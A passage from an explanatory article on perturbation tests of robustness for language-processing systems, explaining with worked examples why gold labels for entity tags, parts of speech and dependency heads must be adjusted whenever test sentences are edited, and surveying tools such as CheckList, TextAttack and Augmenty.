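# Perturbation tests of robustness in language processing, and why text and labels must be changed together

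## What is being tested, and how does a perturbation test work?

A perturbation test measures how much a language-processing program depends on the exact form of its input text. The tester takes texts that people have already labeled with the correct answers, makes small, controlled changes to them, and runs the program on both versions. A change, or perturbation, may be a typing error, a synonym or a different person's name. The program is robust to a change if it does about as well on the altered texts as on the originals.

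Researchers turned to such tests because the standard evaluation can overestimate how well a program performs in real use. Normally they set aside part of a dataset during training and score the program on that part. As Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues argued in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), the score can be too high because these examples come from the same source as the training data and share its quirks. In *Robustness Gym* (2021), Goel, Rajani and colleagues gave the example of a program that finds names in news articles. It becomes less accurate as new names enter the news, but testing it on old articles does not reveal the decline.

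### One sentence, three sets of labels

Some programs give a single answer for a whole text, such as "positive" for a film review. Others label every token, meaning each word or punctuation mark, and perturbation tests of these programs take more care. The sentence "Jane Doe visited Paris." has five tokens and can illustrate three such tasks. Each token has the following gold labels, which are the reference annotations a tester uses to score a program's output.

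| Position | Token | Entity tag | Part of speech | Head | Relation to head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jane | B-PER | PROPN | 3 | nsubj |
| 2 | Doe | I-PER | PROPN | 1 | flat |
| 3 | visited | O | VERB | 0 | root |
| 4 | Paris | B-LOC | PROPN | 3 | obj |
| 5 | . | O | PUNCT | 3 | punct |

Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them by type. The tags in the table follow the scheme that Tjong Kim Sang (2002) described in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task*, the report on a competition for such programs in Spanish and Dutch. B- marks the first word of a name, I- marks any further word of the same name, and O marks a word outside all names. PER stands for person and LOC for location. The tags B-PER I-PER mark "Jane Doe" as one span (a run of consecutive tokens) that names one person. The data for the following year's competition uses a different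 convention, in which B- appears only where two names of the same type are adjacent, so "Jane" would be tagged I-PER.

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each token its grammatical class, here proper noun, verb or punctuation mark.

A dependency parser works out a sentence's grammar by linking each word to the word it depends on, its head. "Jane" is the subject of "visited" and "Paris" is its object, so both have "visited" as their head. The links form a tree in which one word, the root, has no head, every other word has exactly one, and a single path leads from the root to each word, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in their textbook chapter *Dependency Parsing*. Neither part of a name like "Jane Doe" is clearly the head of the other. Universal Dependencies, an open project that annotates grammar in more than 100 languages, attaches every later word of a name to the first under its *flat*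 guideline, so the head of "Doe" is "Jane".

In Universal Dependencies' *CoNLL-U Format*, each word has its own line, and its head is recorded as the position of another word in the sentence, or as 0 if the word is the root. The label on "Paris" is therefore "3", which is correct only while "visited" is the third word.

### Scoring the output

The simplest score is token accuracy, the share of tokens with the right label. A tagger that labels "Doe" a common noun and the other four tokens correctly scores 80%.

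For names, token accuracy is a poor guide because most words belong to no name. The English test set that Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003) described in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* has 46,435 tokens and 5,648 names, about one name for every eight tokens. A program that tagged every word O would find nothing and still get most tokens right. Both competitions used entity-level F1 instead, which works on whole names. Precision (P) is the share of the names the program found that are correct, recall (R) is the share of the gold names that it found, and

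F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A name counts as correct only if its boundaries and its type both match the gold annotation. Suppose a recogniser marks "Jane", which is only half of the person's name, as a person and "Paris" as a location. One of the two names it marked is right, and it has found one of the two gold names, so P = 1/2, R = 1/2 and F1 = 1/2. If it marks only "Paris", then P = 1, R = 1/2 and F1 = 2/3. The first result scores lower, although it has four of the five token tags right and the second has three, because half a name counts as both a wrong find and a miss. *Old Content and Modern Tools* (2016), a study of name recognition in old Finnish newspapers, describes the exact-match criteria as strict, especially for names of several parts. In a perturbation test, an edit that makes a recogniser lose one word of a long name therefore lowers the score at least as much as an edit that makes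 it misread the whole name.

A parser's unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of tokens with the right head, and its labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share with both the right head and the right relation. If a parser wrongly attaches "Doe" to "visited", and correctly attaches "Paris" to "visited" but with the wrong relation, then UAS is 4/5 and LAS is 3/5. Jurafsky and Martin reject scoring whole sentences as right or wrong because it is too pessimistic. Most sentences contain some error, and the score would hardly move when a parser improved.

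When a parser has to split raw text into words itself, its words may not match the gold ones. Universal Dependencies' *Evaluation*, the rules for a 2018 parsing competition, handles this by first aligning the two sets of words by the characters they cover. A link counts only if both of its ends match gold words, and LAS becomes an F1 score over links. Perturbations can cause such mismatches. For example, deleting the space in "visited Paris" may leave the parser with four tokens where the gold annotation has five.

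### The procedure

The test itself has five steps.

1. Take a test set with gold labels that the model has not seen in training. This is the clean set.
2. Apply one kind of perturbation to it at a stated rate, which gives the perturbed set.
3. Correct the gold labels wherever the edit has made them wrong.
4. Run the same model, without retraining, on both sets.
5. Compute the same score on both and compare.

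A keystroke error replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, as in "Jane Doe visited Psris." A reader can still recognise Paris, and all five tokens remain with their labels still correct, so nothing needs correcting in step 3. If the recogniser finds both names in the clean sentence but only "Jane Doe" in the altered one, its F1 falls from 1 to 2/3. A real test makes this comparison over hundreds or thousands of sentences.

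The rate needs stating because damage usually grows with it. It also needs defining, because it can be a share of words or a share of documents. One recipe in TextAttack, a Python library for altering text, changes a tenth of the words in each text by default, according to its *Augmenter Recipes API* documentation. Other tools let the user set the share of documents to alter. "Ten per cent" may therefore mean a little damage to every text or full damage to one text in ten, and scores from the two are not comparable.

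Step 5 can give a misleading result when a perturbation applies to only some of the sentences. A name swap, for example, needs a sentence that contains a name. Sentences with names may be harder than the rest, and comparing the altered sentences with the whole clean set would then wrongly blame the edit for that difficulty. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *FLUKE* by scoring, for each perturbation, only the originals that had an altered counterpart. Their study is a good example of current practice. GPT-4o, a large language model, wrote the edits, and the researchers discarded any that changed more characters than expected, so that they could attribute a difference in score to one feature of the language. For the classification tasks, among which they counted entity recognition, four annotators checked each altered text and labelled it afresh without seeing the original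 labels. The models tested ranged from BERT, a small model from 2018, to GPT-5.

Suppose a model's F1 is 0.90 on clean sentences and 0.81 on the same sentences with keystroke errors. If the labels are right and a person could still label the altered text, the errors caused the nine-point drop, because nothing else changed. The model was relying on some feature of the spelling that does not affect the correct answer. The drop does not measure the loss in everyday use, since the tester chose the error rate and real users may type better or worse. Results from small samples also need caution. For example, Otmakhova and colleagues had around 100 altered texts for each perturbation and task, so a single text could change accuracy by about one percentage point.

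### Average case and worst case

The procedure above places the edit at random, so the result is an average over the possible edits. This suits questions about accidental errors, such as those from hurried typing or bad scanning. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a test of this kind by swapping one character with its neighbour in tweets to airlines. The five sentiment models they tested changed their predictions in 3.8% to 10.4% of cases.

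An attack searches for the edit that does the most harm. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a search problem with four parts. A transformation proposes edits, such as synonyms for each word. Constraints rule out edits that change the text too much. A goal function defines success, such as a change in the classifier's label. A search method decides which edits to try next, querying the model as it goes. In the paper's example, the classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After the search replaces "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier labels the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

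The two approaches can give very different pictures of the same model. If a text allows 200 different one-letter edits and four of them make the classifier err, a random edit causes an error 2% of the time, while a search that tries them all always succeeds. Morris and colleagues reported accuracy under attack for a small neural network that they had trained on 3,000 sentences for sentiment. It classified 77.30% of the unmodified test sentences correctly. Accuracy fell to 23.46% under DeepWordBug, an attack that edits characters, and to 2.23% under TextFooler, which swaps in similar words. These figures and the tweet results come from different models and measures, so the size of the gap should not be taken literally, but its direction is what the arithmetic suggests.

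Whether to test the worst case or the average case depends on who is making the edits. A spammer will try different spellings until one gets past the filter, so the worst case matters there. People who misspell "Paris" aren't trying to defeat a parser, so the average case is more relevant. Attacks also make it harder to compare models, because the search queries the model and so produces a different set of altered texts for each one, whereas a random perturbation gives every model the same texts. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 117 ways of altering text, offered average-case testing from the start and left worst-case testing for later.

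The same tools can also alter training data, to try to fix the weaknesses that altered test sets measure. Morris and colleagues trained a network for 20 rounds on texts that TextFooler had altered. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.23% to 29.63%, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 77.30% to 61.85%. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model has already trained on the perturbation being tested, since a good score may show only that it has learned to cope with that kind of edit.

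### The early tools

Testers were already altering texts to see whether programs coped, but three projects in 2020 and 2021 gave the practice a common form. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, adapted a method from software engineering in which testers check a program's outputs without looking inside it. Besides small sets of hand-made, labelled examples, it has invariance tests, in which the output should stay the same after an edit, and directional tests, in which it should change in a known way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. Neither kind of test needs gold labels, because the tester compares the program's outputs before and after the edit. TextAttack, also from 2020, collected 16 attacks in one library. Robustness Gym, from 2021, put four sorts of evaluation under one interface: perturbations,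 attacks, subsets of existing data, and purpose-made test sets. Goel and colleagues tried it with a Salesforce team that ran a commercial sentiment model, and found that performance fell on 12 of 172 sets of test examples, by up to 18%.

Perturbation tests typically checked a single label, such as sentiment. Thirteen of TextAttack's 16 attacks try to change one label, either a classifier's output or a judgement of whether one sentence follows from another. Even CheckList's named-entity tests check sentiment. They replace "San Jose" with "Denver" in a tweet and check that the predicted sentiment stays the same. Google's commercial service failed this check in 20.8% of cases. The tests don't check whether the system recognises Denver as a place.

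Part of the reason is that research at the time concentrated on classification, as Morris and colleagues remarked. The other part is that a film review has one label for the whole text, so a tool can delete a word or add three and the label is still right as long as the opinion stays the same. TextAttack's augmenters therefore take a string of characters and return strings, with no place for labels on individual words.

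Invariance tests are also easiest to run when the model outputs a single label, because the tester only has to check whether that label changed. A tagger labels each token, so it gives five labels for "Jane Doe visited Paris." and four for "John visited Paris.", and the two lists cannot be equal. Enevoldsen (2024) used the same replacement to explain why tools that edit only the text had stayed with classification. After the edit, the original labels no longer line up with the words, and a tester who scores against them will misjudge the model. The paper presents *Augmenty*, a library that changes the annotations along with the text.

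## What happens to the score if the text changes and the labels do not?

In Enevoldsen's example, replacing "Jane Doe" with "John" leaves "John visited Paris." with four tokens but five labels of each kind. Suppose the tester forgets to adjust the labels, and the software drops the fifth of each kind because it has no matching token. The table compares these unadjusted labels with the correct ones.

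| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | John | visited | Paris | . |
| Entity tags, correct | B-PER | O | B-LOC | O |
| Entity tags, unadjusted | B-PER | I-PER | O | B-LOC |
| Parts of speech, correct | PROPN | VERB | PROPN | PUNCT |
| Parts of speech, unadjusted | PROPN | PROPN | VERB | PROPN |
| Heads, correct | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Heads, unadjusted | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A perfect system marks "John" as a person and "Paris" as a location. But in the unadjusted tags, the person is "John visited" and the location is the full stop. Neither of the system's entities matches a gold entity, so its entity-level F1 is 0.

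Scored against the unchanged labels, a perfect part-of-speech tagger gets one token in four right, and only because both sentences begin with a proper noun. A useless program that tagged every token as a proper noun would get three in four right.

The parser's UAS and LAS are both 0 in 4. Heads are affected more than tags because they can go wrong in two ways. A label may sit on the wrong word, and the number in it may point to the wrong word. "John" now has the head label that belonged to "Jane", and both are the subject of "visited", but the label is the number 3, and the third word is now "Paris". The score is exactly zero partly because the first word of a name is treated as its head, a rule that Universal Dependencies calls arbitrary in principle. If the last word of a name were the head, the old list would begin with 2, which happens to be the right head for "John", and UAS would be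 1 in 4.

How much the score drops also depends on where the edit falls. In "Paris welcomed Jane Doe.", the same replacement comes near the end, so "Paris" keeps its correct tag. F1 is then 1/2 and UAS is 3/4. Tags before the edit always stay correct, but heads before it can become wrong. In "Yesterday Jane Doe visited Paris.", the label for "Yesterday" gives the fourth word as its head, but after the replacement the verb is the third word.

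### Why nothing warns the tester

Five labels for four tokens often cause no error, because Python's built-in zip function, a common way to pair two lists, silently stops at the end of the shorter one. Checking that the lists have the same length would catch this case, but it would miss two edits whose effects on length cancel out. If "Jane Doe" becomes "John" and "Paris" becomes "San Francisco", the sentence has five tokens again. The old tags now mark "John visited" as a person and "Francisco" as a location, and the perfect system again gets an F1 of 0.

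Checking the form of the labels doesn't help much either. UFAL's *conll18_ud_eval.py* (2018), the scoring script for the 2018 parsing competition, stops with an error if a sentence has more than one root, a cycle, or a head outside the sentence. The old heads, 3 1 0 3, pass all of these checks. They describe a well-formed tree in which "Paris" is the root, "John" and the full stop depend on "Paris", and "visited" depends on "John". The tree makes no grammatical sense, but the script can't detect that. It would catch the same mistake if "In May Jane Doe left" became "In May John left", because the old heads of "May" and "Jane" are both 5, the position of the verb, and the new sentence has only four words.

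The script compares the characters of the gold file with those of the system's output and stops if they differ. A tester who ran a parser on "John visited Paris." and scored it against the untouched file for "Jane Doe visited Paris." would get an error message. The danger is that someone puts the new words into the gold file but keeps the old labels, because the characters then match and the script prints a score.

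### Token numbers and character offsets

The labels so far are attached to token numbers, but many datasets store a name by its character offsets, its start and end positions in the text. spaCy, the Python library on which Augmenty builds, accepts names in this form. According to spaCy's *Top-level Functions*, each name is a triple of start, end and type. Counting begins at 0, and the end is the position just after the last character. In "Jane Doe visited Paris.", the person runs from 0 to 8 and the location from 17 to 22.

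Replacing "Jane Doe" with "Anna Berg" leaves every label tied to a token number correct, because both names have two words. But "Anna Berg" is one character longer, so the person's span now runs from 0 to 9 and every later offset rises by one, which puts "Paris" at 18 to 23. The old offsets pick out "Anna Ber" as the person and a space followed by "Pari" as the location.

A swap can also break the token labels and leave the offsets correct. "Jonathan" has eight letters, the same length as "Jane Doe" with its space, so after that swap the offsets 0 to 8 and 17 to 22 are still right, but the token labels fail just as they did for "John". Neither way of storing labels is safer in general, because token numbers stay correct after any edit that keeps the number and order of the tokens, and offsets stay correct after any edit that keeps the number and order of the characters.

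Wrong offsets are easier to notice than wrong token labels because they tend to fall inside words. When spaCy converts offsets to token tags, it writes a hyphen wherever a name's offsets don't fit the token boundaries, and its training algorithm treats those tags as missing. "Anna Ber" would therefore produce hyphens, whereas the old token labels for "John" look like any other labels. Treating the tags as missing prevents false errors but loses some data. spaCy's *Scorer* likewise skips tokens without gold values when it scores tags and parses. A tester who does the same for names drops the ones the edit affected, so the score covers only the others.

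### When the system splits the text differently

Even replacing one character with another can change how tokens are numbered if the system splits the raw text into tokens itself.

DaCy's *Robustness and Biases* contains an example of this, although it presents the sentence only as a sample of typing errors. DaCy is a set of Danish language-processing models, and Enevoldsen first wrote the code behind Augmenty to test it. The sentence begins "Peter Schmeichel mener også, at", meaning "Peter Schmeichel also thinks that". In the gold annotation, "også" is the fourth token and the comma is the fifth. With keystroke errors in 5% of characters, the comma becomes an "l", and a program that separates words at spaces and punctuation would treat the resulting "ogsål" as one token.

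The gold annotation has 22 tokens, but such a program finds 21. From the comma on, every token in its output is one place earlier than in the gold annotation, so "England" is token 21 in the gold annotation and token 20 in the output. If the tester compares the lists position by position, a recogniser that finds both "Peter Schmeichel" and "England" gets credit only for "Peter Schmeichel".

The gold side keeps its 22 tokens because of how the tools make the errors. The source code of both DaCy and Augmenty changes characters inside each gold token, joins the tokens into a new text and then splits that text into tokens again. The gold annotation still has a separate fifth token, which is now "l" but has the comma's labels. DaCy's documentation states the assumption that such an edit does not change the tokens' tags. This is reasonable for its own example, "vonde" for the verb "vinde" (win),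 but harder to defend for a comma that has become a letter.

Matching gold and predicted tokens by their characters, as the 2018 competition rules require, keeps the error local. For this reason, spaCy's *Example*, the object that holds a gold document and a predicted one, includes a map between their tokens. In an example from Universal Dependencies, a German parser that fails to split the comma from "Stadt," (city) loses only the links to and from that piece. Likewise, the parser that reads "ogsål" loses the links of "også" and the comma. If no other word depends on either of them and the parser gets the other 20 links right, precision is 20/21, recall is 20/22, and LAS as an F1 score is 40/43, or 93%. The single wrong keystroke lowers the score by seven points but doesn't affect the 17 tokens after it.

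Constituency parsers group words into nested phrases, and EVALB is the standard program for scoring them. *A Novel Alignment-based Approach for PARSEVAL Measures* (Jo, Park and Park, 2024) points out that EVALB cannot evaluate a parse whose tokens differ from the gold ones. In the paper's example, the gold annotation splits "can't" into "ca" and "n't", while the system has "can" and "not". The paper's method aligns the words before comparing the phrases, and it gives the parse full marks because all five phrases match. Expanding contractions is a natural perturbation, so a tester who relied on EVALB could get no score for a parser that had made no mistake.

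Sometimes the new tokens have no correct labels. Scanning software can misplace spaces, as in an example from the notebook *ocr label propagation.ipynb*, where "New York is big" becomes "New Yo rkis big". Both versions have four tokens, so each token can still be given one of the old labels. But "rkis" contains the end of a place name and a whole verb, so neither "place" nor "outside a name" describes it. An annotator has to choose a rule for labeling such tokens, and scores will depend on that rule.

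Modern language models split words into smaller pieces called subwords, so a model may produce several predictions for one word. *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025) describes a common solution, which is to use the first subword's prediction for the whole word. A typing error may break "Paris" into more subwords, but under this rule the word still gets one label and the token numbers do not change. The extra subwords can lower the score in another way if the model limits the length of its input. NERDA, one of the Danish recognisers that DaCy compared, accepts at most 128 subwords and cuts off the rest. Many keystroke errors can push a text over that limit, and the recogniser then misses any names beyond the cut. The labels are correct in this case and the drop in score is real, but it comes from the length limit, not from the recogniser's ability to read misspelt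 names.

### Which edits are harmless

For labels tied to token numbers, an edit is harmless if it replaces each token with exactly one token and keeps the order. The table applies this rule to several edits of "Jane Doe visited Paris."

| Edit | New text | Old token labels | Old character offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystroke error in a letter | Jane Doe visited Psris. | correct | correct |
| Name with as many words but more letters | Anna Berg visited Paris. | correct | wrong |
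| Name with fewer words but as many characters | Jonathan visited Paris. | wrong | correct |
| Inserted word | Jane Doe often visited Paris. | wrong | wrong |
| Deleted word | Doe visited Paris. | wrong | wrong |
| Merged words | Jane Doe visitedParis. | wrong | wrong |
| Split word | Jane Doe vis ited Paris. | wrong | wrong |

"Wrong" here means that at least one label is wrong, usually from the edit onwards. The harmless edits keep each label in the right position, but a new word in the same place may still need a different label if it changes the meaning or the grammar.

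Changing the order of words misaligns the labels, which is easy to overlook because the number of tokens stays the same. If "visited" and "Paris" trade places, the sentence becomes "Jane Doe Paris visited." A perfect recogniser now scores an F1 of 1/2 against the old tags, because the location label has landed on "visited". A perfect parser scores 1 in 5. It is marked wrong even on "Jane" and the full stop, which did not move, because their old labels point to position 3, where the verb used to be. *An Analysis of Simple Data Augmentation for Named Entity Recognition* (2020) notes that random deletion and word swaps are among the standard ways of altering text for classification. A tester who uses them with token labels has the same problem, which a tool can avoid by moving each label with its word.

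Names cause misalignment most often because they vary so much in length. In an example from Augmenty's *Getting Started*, an entity swap replaces a one-word name with "The SpaCy Universe" twice in one sentence, which grows from 16 tokens to 20. If the labels don't change, words are two positions away from their labels after the first replacement and four after the second.

In a more extreme case, *RockNER* (2021), which tests recognisers with unfamiliar names, replaces "New Year" in a sentence about a holiday with "Restoration Day of the Independent Czech State", so two tokens become seven. The correct gold label covers all seven words as an event, but the recogniser wrongly tagged a nationality inside the name. If the two old event labels were left in place, they would cover only "Restoration Day", and a system that correctly found the whole name would score zero, the same as this recogniser.

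### Comparing systems on a whole test set

Suppose a test set has 100 sentences with two names each, and an entity swap puts all the labels out of place in 30 of them. A perfect system marks all 200 names correctly, but the 60 in the affected sentences don't match the gold labels, so precision and recall are both 140/200 and F1 is 70.

For an imperfect system, write C for the number of correct names, M for the number the system marks and G for the number of gold names. Since P = C/M and R = C/G, the formula for F1 becomes

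F1 = 2C / (M + G).

Out-of-place labels reduce C and leave M and G as they were. If they affect a share d of the sentences, and the system's mistakes are spread evenly over the test set, then C falls to (1 − d)C and the measured F1 is (1 − d) times the true one. With d = 0.3, the invented corpus gives these results for systems that the swap does not trouble at all:

| System | F1 with correct labels | F1 with unadjusted labels | Apparent loss |
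|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| A | 95 | 66.5 | 28.5 |
| B | 80 | 56 | 24 |

None of these systems has become worse, yet all of them appear fragile, and the better systems appear more fragile. System A seems to lose 4.5 points more than system B, which shrinks the gap between them from 15 points to 10.5. Dividing each loss by the original score would remove this false difference, since both scores fall by 30%, but both systems would still appear 30% worse than they are.

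Worse, the test can't detect a real weakness in the affected sentences. Suppose system B does have trouble with the new names, and its F1 in those 30 sentences falls from 80 to 40 while A's stays at 95. With correct labels, B's score over the whole corpus would be about 68, a loss of 12 points, while A would lose none. With unadjusted labels, B would still score 56, because the score comes entirely from the 70 sentences whose labels stayed in place, however well or badly B does in the other 30. The tester would conclude that A is the less robust system, although only B is sensitive to the names.

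In practice the share would usually be smaller, since some names come before the edit and keep their labels. But real effects can be small too. *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?* (2022) tested three recognisers with overall F1 scores between 88.6 and 89.1 on the original test set. Replacing people's names lowered their scores by about three points at most, apart from one drop of five, and this changed which system came first. At a score of 89, out-of-place labels on 3.4% of the names would produce a three-point loss even if the recogniser handled the new names as well as the old ones.

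If the same share of labels is wrong for every system, every score falls by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. But the share can differ between systems that split the text in different ways. With two recognisers scoring 89.1 and 88.6, the better one would fall behind if mismatched labels affected only about 0.6% more of its names.

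## How can the text and its labels be changed together?

Labels are easiest to correct during the edit, when the program has a record of which tokens it is removing and adding, so it can update the labels with simple arithmetic. Correcting them later from only the old and new texts requires comparing the two to reconstruct that record. Joint augmentation avoids this step by changing the text and its gold labels in the same operation.

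### Mapping old positions to new ones

Suppose an edit replaces the tokens from position s to position e with k new tokens. The length of the sentence changes by

d = k − (e − s + 1).

Every token outside the replaced span survives, and a function f gives its new position:

f(i) = i if i < s, and f(i) = i + d if i > e.

Setting f(0) = 0 helps, because the root has 0 in place of a head. In an insertion, the replaced span is empty, and in a deletion, k = 0. Once the program has f, it can correct all the labels in five steps.

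1. Copy the part of speech of each surviving token to its new position, and label the new tokens by rule. For a person's name, the rule can be that every word is a proper noun.
2. Store each name as a start, an end and a type. Pass the start and end of every untouched name through f, let the new name run from s to s + k − 1, and write out the B- and I- tags again.
3. Renumber the heads of the surviving tokens. If a token's old head was h and h survived, its new head is f(h). If h was inside the replaced span, its new head is the head word of the new span.
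4. Attach the new span. Its head word takes over the relation and the renumbered head of the old span's head word, and the other new words attach inside the span.
5. Check that the heads still form a valid tree, and discard the sentence if they don't.

Replacing "John" with "Mary Ann Smith" in "John visited Paris." gives s = e = 1 and k = 3, so d = 2. The function f moves "visited" from position 2 to 4, "Paris" from 3 to 5 and the full stop from 4 to 6. The old heads were 2 0 2 2.

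| New position | Token | Entity tag | Part of speech | Head | Relation | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary | B-PER | PROPN | 4 | nsubj | "John", with head 2 renumbered to 4 |
| 2 | Ann | I-PER | PROPN | 1 | flat | rule for names |
| 3 | Smith | I-PER | PROPN | 1 | flat | rule for names |
| 4 | visited | O | VERB | 0 | root | old token 2 |
| 5 | Paris | B-LOC | PROPN | 4 | obj | old token 3, with head 2 renumbered to 4 |
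| 6 | . | O | PUNCT | 4 | punct | old token 4, with head 2 renumbered to 4 |

If the dataset stores names by character offsets, the program can calculate the new offsets from the new text once the token spans are right. Here the person's name has offsets 0 to 14 and the location has offsets 23 to 28.

No other word depended on "John", so nothing needed redirecting in step 3. In "The United Nations met.", by contrast, "The" and "United" both depend on "Nations", and the heads are 3 3 4 0 4. If a tester replaces "United Nations" with "Senate", "The" must now depend on "Senate". "Senate" also replaces "Nations" as the subject of "met", so the new heads are 2 3 0 3.

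The head word of the old span is the word whose own head lies outside the span. If two words in the span have heads outside it, there is no single place to attach the replacement, so skipping the sentence is safest.

The tree check in step 5 is necessary but weak, since the old heads of "Jane Doe visited Paris." passed it even when applied to the shorter sentence. A better check compares words instead of numbers: every surviving word whose head also survived should still depend on the same word, and a surviving root should still be the root. The unadjusted heads 3 1 0 3 for "John visited Paris." fail this check because they make "visited", which was the root, depend on "John".

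When a sentence contains several names, replacing the first moves all the later ones. DaCy's code keeps a running total of the tokens added so far and shifts each name's position by that amount. TextFlint, another library for robustness tests, replaces the names from last to first, which leaves the positions of the remaining names unchanged. If there is a parse, its heads need renumbering after every replacement, whichever order is used, because a word near the start of a sentence can depend on one near the end.

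### How Augmenty does it

Augmenty, Enevoldsen's library, works on spaCy's Doc, an object that holds a text together with its annotations. Its augmenters, the functions that make the edits, take an Example, which is spaCy's pair of gold and predicted documents, and return a new Example. According to Augmenty's introduction, raw text would not work because it contains no labels to correct. Labels can still be lost when using the library. According to Augmenty's *Utilities*, the function `augmenty.docs` returns labelled documents, while `augmenty.texts` returns only strings.

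According to its project page, Augmenty corrects labels "as far as possible", and its source code shows how far that is for each edit. In the simplest case, synonym replacement, the code copies the gold annotations into lists, one for each kind of label, and changes only the list of word forms. It then joins the words into a new text and builds a new Example from the text and the lists. Entity tags and heads stay correct because one token replaces another.

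Other labels may become wrong when a synonym replaces a word. If "perform" replaces "act", as in an example from the documentation, the lemma label (the word's dictionary form) stays "act". WordNet, the English dictionary database from which the Augmenty library can take synonyms, lists words in their base forms, so in one of the library's demonstrations "developed" becomes "build_up". VERB is still the right part of speech, but a finer tag for past participles would now be wrong. The code doesn't skip names either, and in the same demonstration the company Explosion becomes "Plosion".

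Entity replacement needs much more work. In DaCy, where Augmenty's code began, the function for replacing people's names has a rule for each kind of label:

| Label | First word of the new name | Further words |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma | the word itself | the word itself |
| Part of speech | same as the old first word | PROPN |
| Finer tag | PROPN | PROPN |
| Morphological features | blank | blank |
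| Head | the old first word's head, renumbered | the first word of the new name |
| Relation | same as the old first word | flat |
| Entity tag | B-PER, or U-PER if the name has one word | I-PER, with L-PER for the last word |

The L- and U- tags come from a variant of the B- and I- scheme in which L- marks the last word of a name and U- marks a one-word name. For "Mary Ann Smith visited Paris." these rules give the same tree as the worked example.

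The rules suit the Danish data the function was written for, but they can fail on other data. English corpora often use NNP as the finer tag for a proper noun, so if the function writes PROPN in that column, a tagger that correctly predicts NNP would be marked wrong on every replaced name.

The rules also assume that the first word of a name is its head. Some annotation schemes for English use the last word, so that "Jane" depends on "Doe" and "Doe" on "visited". If the function replaced "Jane Doe" with "John" in such a corpus, it would keep the head of "Jane", which was "Doe", and renumber it to "John". "John" would then be its own head, which is how spaCy marks a root. The sentence would have two roots, "John" and "visited", and the tree check would catch the mistake.

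By default, DaCy's function avoids most of these problems because it keeps the number of words in the name. The tester gives it a pattern, such as a first name followed by a last name, and it replaces as many words as the pattern covers. With a two-word pattern, a three-word name keeps its old third word, so "Kenneth Christian Enevoldsen" can become "John Eriksen Enevoldsen". The renumbering matters when the tester turns on an option that forces every name to the length of the pattern.

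Renumbering is easy to get wrong. Augmenty's change log lists fixes for dependency annotations after an entity swap, for replacement with a shorter name, and for token swaps in one-token texts. The notes for version 1.3.4 (2023) also list a fix for offsets that fell outside the range of the head annotations. A tester who relies on such a library should therefore print a few altered sentences with their labels before scoring anything, and note the version used.

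### Swapping, deleting and inserting tokens

When two neighbouring tokens swap places, their labels have to move with them. The map is f(i) = j and f(j) = i, and every head that was i or j changes according to the same map. If "visited" and "Paris" are swapped in "Jane Doe visited Paris.", the heads change from 3 1 0 3 3 to 4 1 4 0 4. Whether the labels of such a scrambled sentence are still correct in any useful sense is a separate question.

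Some swaps break a name apart. If "Doe" and "visited" trade places, the result is "Jane visited Doe Paris.", where the person's name is no longer a continuous run of tokens. According to Augmenty's *Token-based* reference page, the swap function by default never exchanges a word inside a name with one outside it, unless the name has only one word. It also leaves the ends of sentences alone. A tester who wants more drastic scrambling can switch off both protections, but the function then no longer corrects the entity labels or the markers of where sentences start, so the tester has to correct them separately.

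Deletion is harder because other words may depend on the deleted one. Deleting "Jane" leaves "Doe visited Paris.", where "Doe" has no head. A rule can repair this by giving "Doe" the head and relation that "Jane" had, and the tag of "Doe" must change from I-PER to B-PER. Deleting "visited" leaves three words without a head, and no simple rule gives "Jane Doe Paris." a sensible tree. Augmenty's guide to training a tagger and a parser rules out token deletion for this reason. A tester could still delete words on which nothing depends, such as "often" in "Jane Doe often visited Paris."

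Insertion has the opposite problem, since the new token has no labels. If the tool inserts "often" before a verb, the tester can write a rule in advance: the entity tag is O, the part of speech is adverb, the head is the verb, and the relation is advmod, the label for an adverb that modifies another word. If the tool inserts a random word from a vocabulary, as one of Augmenty's augmenters does by default, the word may have no correct head. Testers can then use random insertions to test an entity recogniser, provided that the inserted words aren't names and don't fall inside one, but not to test a parser.

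### What a tool without labels can do

Dhole and colleagues asked NL-Augmenter's many contributors to write each transformation to a fixed interface. The interface they show as an example, SentenceOperation, takes a sentence as a string and returns a list of strings. Their example transformation changes the sums of money in a sentence. If the new sum has more tokens than the old one, the transformation returns no information that a tester could use to move the labels.

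The collection also has an interface for tagged text, TaggingOperation, whose main function takes a list of tokens and a list of tags. Erlemar (2021) used it to write ShuffleWithinSegments, which divides a sentence into runs of tokens with the same label and randomly decides whether to shuffle each run. Words move only between positions with the same label, so the list of tags stays correct. The interface can hold entity tags or parts of speech but not a parse, whose heads would need correcting even after a shuffle within one run.

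Dhole and colleagues mark 95 transformations in the collection as relevant to text classification but only 25 as relevant to tagging, with some counted under both. Their experiments cover only classification. They ran 17 of the 25 tagging transformations on a sentiment classifier, whose score fell by about 11% on average, but this does not show how taggers would perform. Since these transformations could be used to test a sentiment classifier, many of them probably work on plain strings. If so, a tester would have to recover the labels for tagged text by comparing the old and new tokens.

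Comparing the texts works for small edits. An algorithm that aligns two lists of tokens can find that "visited", "Paris" and the full stop occur in both, and that "Mary Ann Smith" replaced "John", which gives the same map as before. The alignment becomes unreliable when an edit changes many words, or when a word occurs several times and the algorithm matches the wrong copy.

### Swapping whole parts of a sentence

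An entity swap puts a name in the place of another name of the same type. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2021), in *Substructure Substitution*, extended the idea to any labelled part of a sentence. What counts as a part, and as having the same label, depends on the task:

| Task | Part of the sentence | Two parts match if they have the same |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | a run of tokens | sequence of tags |
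| Constituency parsing | a phrase | phrase label, such as noun phrase |
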